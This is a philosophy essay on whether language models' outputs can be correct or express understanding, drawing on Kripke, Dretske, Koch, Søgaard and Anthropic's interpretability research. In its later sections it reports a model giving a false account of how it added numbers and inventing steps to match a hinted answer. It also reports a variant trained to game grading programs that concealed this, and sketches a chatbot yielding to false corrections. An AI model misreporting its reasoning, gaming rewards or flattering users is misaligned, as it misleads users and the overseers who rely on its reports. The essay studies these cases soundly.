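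If that answer works, a standard can arise without anyone setting it, as Millikan claimed for the hoverfly. Calling such a standard "derived" is then misleading, since there is no one to derive it from. Dennett has weakened the contrast between people and machines by showing that our own standards may have a humble origin, but he has not shown that anyone set them for us.

The drinks machine's state came to stand for a different coin without any change inside the machine, and the machine could not have reported the difference. Dennett accepts that if we are like it, we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, a conclusion many people will resist. He also holds that where the evidence supports two interpretations of a person equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is right. In his example, Jones travels without knowing it to a planet where animals called schmorses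 look just like horses, and he sees one through the window. Dennett denies that there must be a fact about whether Jones's thought is a false one about a horse or a true one about a schmorse.

On Jones's first morning there, it is natural to say that he has made a mistake, as the cashier did on her first afternoon. After he has lived there for thirty years and ridden schmorses to work, there may well be no answer to whether he is mistaken. His word may gradually come to stand for schmorses through the way he and his neighbours use it. Nobody can bring this about by buying him, as the franchise holder could by buying the drinks machine.

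Dretske tried to keep the distinction, but he told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it couldn't have it when first made. Its engineers can only assign functions to its states. If it then learns from its environment, those states may acquire functions that nobody assigned, and with them its own standard of correctness. The drinks machine never learns anything, so it doesn't qualify, but the robot might.

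Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when the machine is still learning what a state stands for and the period when it can get things wrong. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because Wittgenstein's pupil could read by the end of his training even though there was no first word that he really read. It is harder for Dretske to explain why training gave the pupil a standard of his own but gave the parrot only a habit that suited its owner.

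## Can a language model's output be correct, or express understanding?

Dretske allowed that an artefact might acquire a standard of its own if it learned from its environment. A language model does learn, though mostly from text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, engineers build a network of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. They feed it a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. In the second stage, engineers train it further on examples of good answers,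 and then on people's rankings of different answers, so that it becomes more likely to give the kind people prefer. The result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### Four standards for one sentence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what colour sunflowers are, and it answers, "Sunflowers are yellow." We can judge this answer by the training target, the public meaning of the words, what developers and users want, or a standard that the system itself follows.

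In the first stage of training, the target is whatever the author of the text wrote next. If a children's story contains the words "sunflowers are blue", the target is "blue", and training penalizes the network for giving a high probability to "yellow". In the second stage, the target depends on how people rank answers, and someone who is wrong about flowers may rank a false answer above a true one.

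The public meaning of the words sets a different standard. As an English sentence, the answer is true if sunflowers are yellow, whatever anyone wrote or preferred. What the user wants sets another standard. The answer helps a gardener choosing flowers for a blue vase, but not a novelist who wanted a line about a planet where sunflowers are purple. The chatbot can succeed with one person and fail with another without changing internally, like the drinks machine that was moved to Panama.

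The woman under the lamp had her own standard of correctness, because she meant yellow by "yellow". If a chatbot had a standard like hers, saying "sunflowers are blue" would be its own mistake and not only a defect in a product.

Public meaning and people's purposes give the chatbot only derived standards. The training target also began as a derived standard, since engineers chose it, but if Dretske is right, training may have given some of the network's states functions that nobody assigned. The system would understand only if it followed a standard itself. Its output can be correct without understanding, just as a mason who knows no English can carve a true English sentence by copying the letters.

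### Do a chatbot's words refer to anything?

Even the public standard applies only if the chatbot's output really consists of English words. Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they think the models string words together by probability without meaning anything. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because its training never connects the words with things.

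The philosopher Steffen Koch replied in 2025 with a theory from another of Kripke's books, *Naming and Necessity*. According to this theory, somebody first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers pick it up from one another in a chain. A person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, because the chain leads back to him. Koch applies the theory to chatbots roughly as follows:

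1. A speaker's name refers to a thing if her use of it belongs to a chain that goes back to the naming of that thing.
2. To join the chain, a person has to intend to use the name for whatever the people she got it from used it for.
3. This intention matters only because it keeps later uses continuous with earlier ones. People are free to give an old name to a new cat, so something has to exclude that.
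4. Engineers build language models to use words as the training text uses them, and a model can't intend to do anything else.
5. So the design does the work of the intention, and the names refer to what they referred to in the training text.

Koch makes the same argument for words for kinds of things, which would include "sunflower".

Mitchell Green objected that models don't use words as people do. A model represents words by their positions in a mathematical space, which it derives from statistics, and it can't see a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that Green was describing what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. Koch adds that the causal theory was meant for people who couldn't recognise the things they name. Both replies seem right, and the second fits how people talk about Aristotle, since few of them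 could have recognised him.

Green proposed a simpler argument, based on what the British philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act. Roughly, this is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" in Swahili without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. If dust settles on a floor in the shape of the same letters, it doesn't form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar. Millière and Buckner explain that, given "The keys to the cabinet", models tend to continue with "are" rather than "is", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. Green concludes that the models' output is language, with its usual meaning.

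Koch replies that Austin required the speaker to utter the words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. A competent speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go" hasn't said "go". But Green can exclude the cough too, since it wasn't sensitive to grammar. And if a model's design can replace the intention to continue a chain, Green may fairly ask why it can't also replace the intention to speak English. In a better objection, Koch imagines uttering a name he has just made up, "Buguhajorishka", which happens to belong to a real person. He hasn't referred to that person, however good his grammar is, because grammar alone can't connect a word with one thing rather than another.

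*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees with Koch that a language model's outputs can be true or false, but attributes this to the designers' intentions. It argues that training doesn't treat online posts as sentences about anything, but uses them as someone might use philosophy books to find out how often "and" occurs. The designers, however, meant the system to give true answers. In one example, a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel" at an email address shared by a father and son of that name. The name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. Similarly, a thermostat's reading of 70.3°F is true if the thermostat is working as its makers intended.

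Part of the essay's evidence against Koch comes from ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. The essay also includes ChatGPT's explanation that such answers reproduce published documents and don't come from looking inside itself, so the answers add little evidence beyond those documents. The thermostat example is more convincing, but it also shows how little this kind of truth requires. In both the essay's account and Koch's, "sunflower" gets its reference from people.

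It is harder to explain how a model's words could get their reference from people when the model introduces a new name. Millière and Buckner discuss Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's example of a model that draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts. No chain connects these names to anything in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model has intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. A more modest possibility is that the user does the naming by accepting the model's labels and starting to use them.

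### Five positions on a map

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two things a system might grasp. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. He finds five positions in the debate:

1. Language models have only syntax, which is a matter of which word forms follow which.
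2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics.
3. They have both, because the way they arrange words internally resembles the way things are arranged in the world.
4. They have both, because they belong to chains of communication like those in Koch's argument.
5. They all have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can have referential semantics, because people have given feedback on their answers.

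Søgaard defends a sixth view, that chatbots and other language models have both kinds of semantics because of their internal arrangement and their connections with people.

Søgaard's case for internal arrangement starts from the positions that a network gives to words. These layouts are so similar across languages that a program can match many words with their translations without a dictionary. Other programs match layouts of words with layouts of images. He argues that this would be impossible if the networks had learned only how words relate to one another.

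But matching one language with another still doesn't connect either with flowers, and resemblances are easy to find. A drawing of a cube fits a triangular prism under a suitable method of projection, and a layout of colour words could fit many things besides colours. Søgaard grants that he has shown only a weak kind of reference, to some representation of the world. He answers the objection that resemblances are easy to find by saying that the network relies on its layout when it draws inferences. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that illustrates such reliance. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered the part of this activity that corresponded to one square, the network predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Later work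 suggested that the network had a large collection of local rules of thumb rather than a single consistent map of the board.

Søgaard thinks the view that only chatbots refer leads to absurdity. Suppose a network is already so good at conversation that feedback changes none of its weights. The network before feedback and the chatbot after it are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot's words refer. If people copied both many times, there would be thousands of identical files that differed only in whether their words refer.

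Anyone who thinks a thing's history can matter already accepts similarly odd results, such as that a perfect copy of a banknote isn't money. Søgaard's example about a slammed door seems more instructive. Two networks learn from the same text to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Both have the same connection with the text's author, but the second doesn't seem to have understood much about doors. So a chain may be enough for reference, which is all Koch claimed, without being enough for understanding.

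### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

If understanding depends partly on what happens inside a network, it helps to look there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the company's attempt to do this with its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers divided the model's activity into features, which are components that respond to something recognisable, and traced how these affect one another. In one test, the model had to add 36 and 59.

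Nobody had programmed the model to do arithmetic. The researchers found that it worked along several paths at once. One path estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. Another used what amounts to an entry in a memorised table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing them.

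An explanation of a sum can report how somebody got the answer, or it can show that the answer is right. The model's explanation was false as a report, but it does prove that 36 + 59 is 95. People also confuse the two. Someone who knows at a glance that 7 + 8 is 15 may explain that two sevens are fourteen and one more makes fifteen, even though she didn't work it out that way. We also wouldn't expect her to describe what her neurons did. But when a person says that she carried the one, she is usually describing something she did, such as writing a small 1 above the tens. The model gave its answer at once, without writing anything first.

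Some newer models write out their steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn that these steps may not be what produces the answer, since models have sometimes done better after training on nonsensical steps.

### What can the circuits tell the quus sceptic?

An engineer who opened Kripke's calculator could look for a metal strip that bends at 57. Anthropic's researchers could look for something similar in their plots of how individual features respond to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that switched on at 57 would show up in such a plot.

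The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that didn't look like sums. These included a list of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end, and references to journal articles, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal began gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model doesn't just store answers to sums it has seen. Somebody who agrees with Lewis that adding is a more natural function than quadding can use this as evidence that the model adds.

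The sceptic will answer that a finite set of features, like a finite set of past answers, fits any function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. He can also ask why it would be a mistake if the last-digit feature one day produced a 4. The researchers would call it a mistake because they know how to add, but nothing in the circuit marks one result as right and another as wrong. The study therefore gives the sceptic one more mechanism to interpret. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

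The study raises a problem for Kripke's view that the designer's intentions determine whether a machine is working properly. Anthropic's engineers presumably wanted correct sums, but they did not plan for the model to combine an estimate with a last digit. Their intentions may determine which answer is right, but not whether the steps are working as they should. If the steps have a standard, it must come from somewhere else, and training is the obvious candidate.

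Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, applied Kripke's problem directly to language models. In one experiment, they gave models a rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write down every step, testing 100 pairs of numbers of each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero.

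They connect such failures with quus, but Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about accuracy. A model that never made an error up to a million digits would still fit countless quus-like functions, and one that fails at 35 digits may just be bad at adding, as people are when they get tired. Another of their results is more relevant to whether a model follows a rule. Qwen3-32B got 90 sums with five-digit numbers right, but for 66 of them it didn't correctly carry out the steps of the rule as written. These results are from older models, and Millière and Buckner report that leading ones increasingly solve competition problems that require valid proofs.

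There is also evidence that models can pick up rules they are unlikely to have seen before. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested several models on rules like those in invented languages, some of which conflicted with how the models usually use words. Every model showed some sign of following each rule except the hardest. This is difficult to explain as repetition of remembered text, but a sceptic can ask which rule a model was following here too.

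### Is the chatbot a signpost or a walker?

McDowell's appeal to custom easily explains how a chatbot's output can be correct. A signpost understands nothing, but it can point the right or wrong way to the village because people use signposts. In the same way, "sunflowers are yellow" can be a true English sentence on a screen because English speakers read it as English. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) gives a related answer to the problem of plus and quus, tracing the norms of language to its social function. It adds that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour. Consistency can't explain correctness by itself, since moths consistently gather round lamps, but a moth that doesn't has made no mistake.

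To understand the sentence, the chatbot would have to be more like the walker than the signpost. Unlike her dog, the walker can follow unfamiliar signposts, put up her own and distrust one she sees. Language models do things that look similar, such as picking up the rules of invented languages and making up names for the parts of a drawing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default, and that features that respond to familiar subjects suppress this refusal.

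McDowell gives no way to tell whether such performances show understanding, because he declines to say what understanding consists of. It wouldn't be enough for him to point out that fellow speakers hear what someone means without interpreting it. Plenty of people hear a chatbot's answers that way, but hearing a meaning in a remark doesn't guarantee that the speaker meant it, as the visitor with the misprinted phrasebook showed.

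Another reason for doubt is that a chatbot that only answers questions has no goal like the walker's. Signposts matter to her because she wants to get to the village. This difference may matter less for systems that also carry out tasks, though people usually choose the tasks.

### Who corrects whom?

Janović and Babič test chatbots against a theory by the philosopher Paul Horwich, on which meaning doesn't essentially involve any "ought". According to Horwich, a word gets its meaning from people's tendency to accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances, a regularity that explains the word's overall use. He calls this regularity an ideal law because, like the gas laws, it leaves out many factors that make actual cases depart from it. A speaker follows a rule implicitly if such a law governs what she does, even if she couldn't state it.

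Janović and Babič think it is reasonable to say that training builds these laws into a model. They hesitate because Horwich later considered a further condition, that a speaker should sometimes correct herself by acting against her first inclination. In their view, a chatbot revises an answer only when somebody prompts it to, and it has no senses to check what it has written.

Both points are weaker than they were. Many current models accept photographs, and in one of Anthropic's tests the model began to answer a request it should have refused, then stopped without intervention at the start of the next sentence. Horwich himself doubted whether self-correction was necessary. Still, revising an answer isn't the same as correcting it, because a revision can make the answer worse.

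Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends a stricter view based on Brandom. On this view, someone who asserts that sunflowers are yellow becomes answerable for the claim, so others may challenge it and the speaker may have to take it back. Sambrotta argues that a language model only conforms to the patterns of this practice, because it is trained to fit statistical regularities without being treated as having committed itself to anything. He rejects the suggestion that a chatbot asserts things on somebody's behalf, since it is usually unclear whose. He also rejects a comparison with a toddler's first attempts at assertion, and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but commit nobody to anything.

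The contrast between statistical training and real correction isn't enough to establish Sambrotta's conclusion. Training rewards a model for prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that the model can do nothing else. A father's shake of the head also contains no commitment if we describe it only as a movement. On Brandom's account, people have commitments because others attribute commitments to them. If people began to treat a chatbot as committed to its answers, Sambrotta would have to say what was still missing.

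He could answer that the chatbot has to keep its commitments. Barman and colleagues point out that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, whereas a model's test answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. A conversation doesn't normally change a model's weights either, so a chatbot that withdraws a claim may make it again later. If a chatbot tells someone to eat a poisonous bulb, her family will complain to the company that made the chatbot. This is a good reason to deny that chatbots are now full members of a practice of mutual correction. But it depends on how people build and treat them, so it might not always hold.

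A chatbot meets Wright's condition of accepting correction only to the extent that it can tell good corrections from bad ones. The case of the lamp can be used to test this. Suppose you send a chatbot a photograph of a white flower under a yellowish lamp, and it calls the flower yellow. When you mention the lamp, it replies that the flower is probably white and that it was wrong. This sounds like the woman at the window. But suppose it would also have given way if the flower had been yellow and you had made up the lamp, even when a second photograph, taken in daylight, showed that you were wrong. Then it was agreeing with you rather than correcting a mistake. When Anthropic gave its model hard sums with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, inventing steps that led to that answer.

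### What does the feedback select for?

The theory that explains correctness by function is the most favourable to language models. Millière and Buckner set out a version in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state has the function of carrying it. As with Millikan's hoverfly, this function can come from a history of selection, which here includes learning, so a state can fail to perform its function.

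Suppose a language model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers could test whether the mistake came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural. They would first find the activity that normally indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. If it indicates plural here, they would change it to singular and leave everything else alone. If the model then produces a singular verb, they have evidence that the misrepresentation caused the mistake. No engineer assigned that state its function, so the standard that makes it wrong seems to belong to the system.

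The colour of sunflowers is a harder case than this grammatical example. Training on text selects states that help predict words, which doesn't obviously give any of them the function of keeping track of flowers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that feedback does give states such functions, because it favours states that contribute to answers which meet standards such as factual accuracy. If they are right, a network trained only on text could still have states whose function is to represent the colours of flowers.

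But people can reward only what they take to be accurate. Feedback may therefore select for answers that the raters approve of, like the flower that pleased McDowell's bystanders. Anthropic mentions an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a variant of Claude to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, whatever those programs' biases. The variant was reluctant to admit this when they asked it directly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue approval, though not that ordinary feedback has this effect.

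A defender can reply as Millikan might about the child who says "yellow" to make her father smile. If the people who reward you often check the facts, being right is usually the best way to please them, and this may explain why the successful states survived. When a program checks a sum, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This defence seems fair for simple questions about sunflowers, but less so for questions on which most raters share a mistake.

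Even if Mollo and Millière are right, the resulting standard of correctness would be like the honeybee's, and a honeybee can't regard a wrong dance as a mistake. Having states that can be false is not enough for the understanding the woman showed at the window.

### Can a model find "42" appropriate?

Ginsborg's counting girl is disposed to say "42" after "40", and she also takes "42" to be what belongs there. A language model certainly has the disposition. It will continue the series with "42", and if someone suggests "43" it will probably produce an objection. The girl's protest was evidence of her attitude because it was hard to see why else she would protest. But the model has learned from text in which many people insist that they are right, so it might produce the same words without any such attitude. The high probability it gives to "42" is not evidence of the attitude either, because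 it is just a measure of the disposition.

One might instead look for the attitude inside the network. Millière and Buckner report that in 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for a belief-like state. It should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, work in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. The methods available then didn't find a state that met these conditions. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained detectors to identify true statements using a model's internal activity, the detectors did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to recognise something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

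The features that suppress Claude's refusals show a similar problem. They sometimes become active because a name is familiar, even though the model has no other information about the person, and the model then gives a made-up answer. Someone studying a network would have to distinguish finding "42" appropriate from finding it familiar. Ginsborg doesn't explain what finding an answer appropriate consists in, so she can't say what to look for.

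The parrot presumably has sensations, but they didn't make it understand "yellow", so a lack of consciousness doesn't fully explain why a language model can't find anything appropriate. Even if somebody proved that a model had feelings, we still wouldn't know whether it understood the word.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires feelings. Sambrotta uses Brandom's distinction between sentience, the kind of awareness animals have, and sapience, the ability to grasp concepts and give reasons. Many people think sapience requires sentience, but Ryan Simonelli argues in a 2026 paper on language models that sapience is possible without it. Sambrotta thinks present models have neither, but he argues that they don't understand because they lack commitments, not because they lack feelings.
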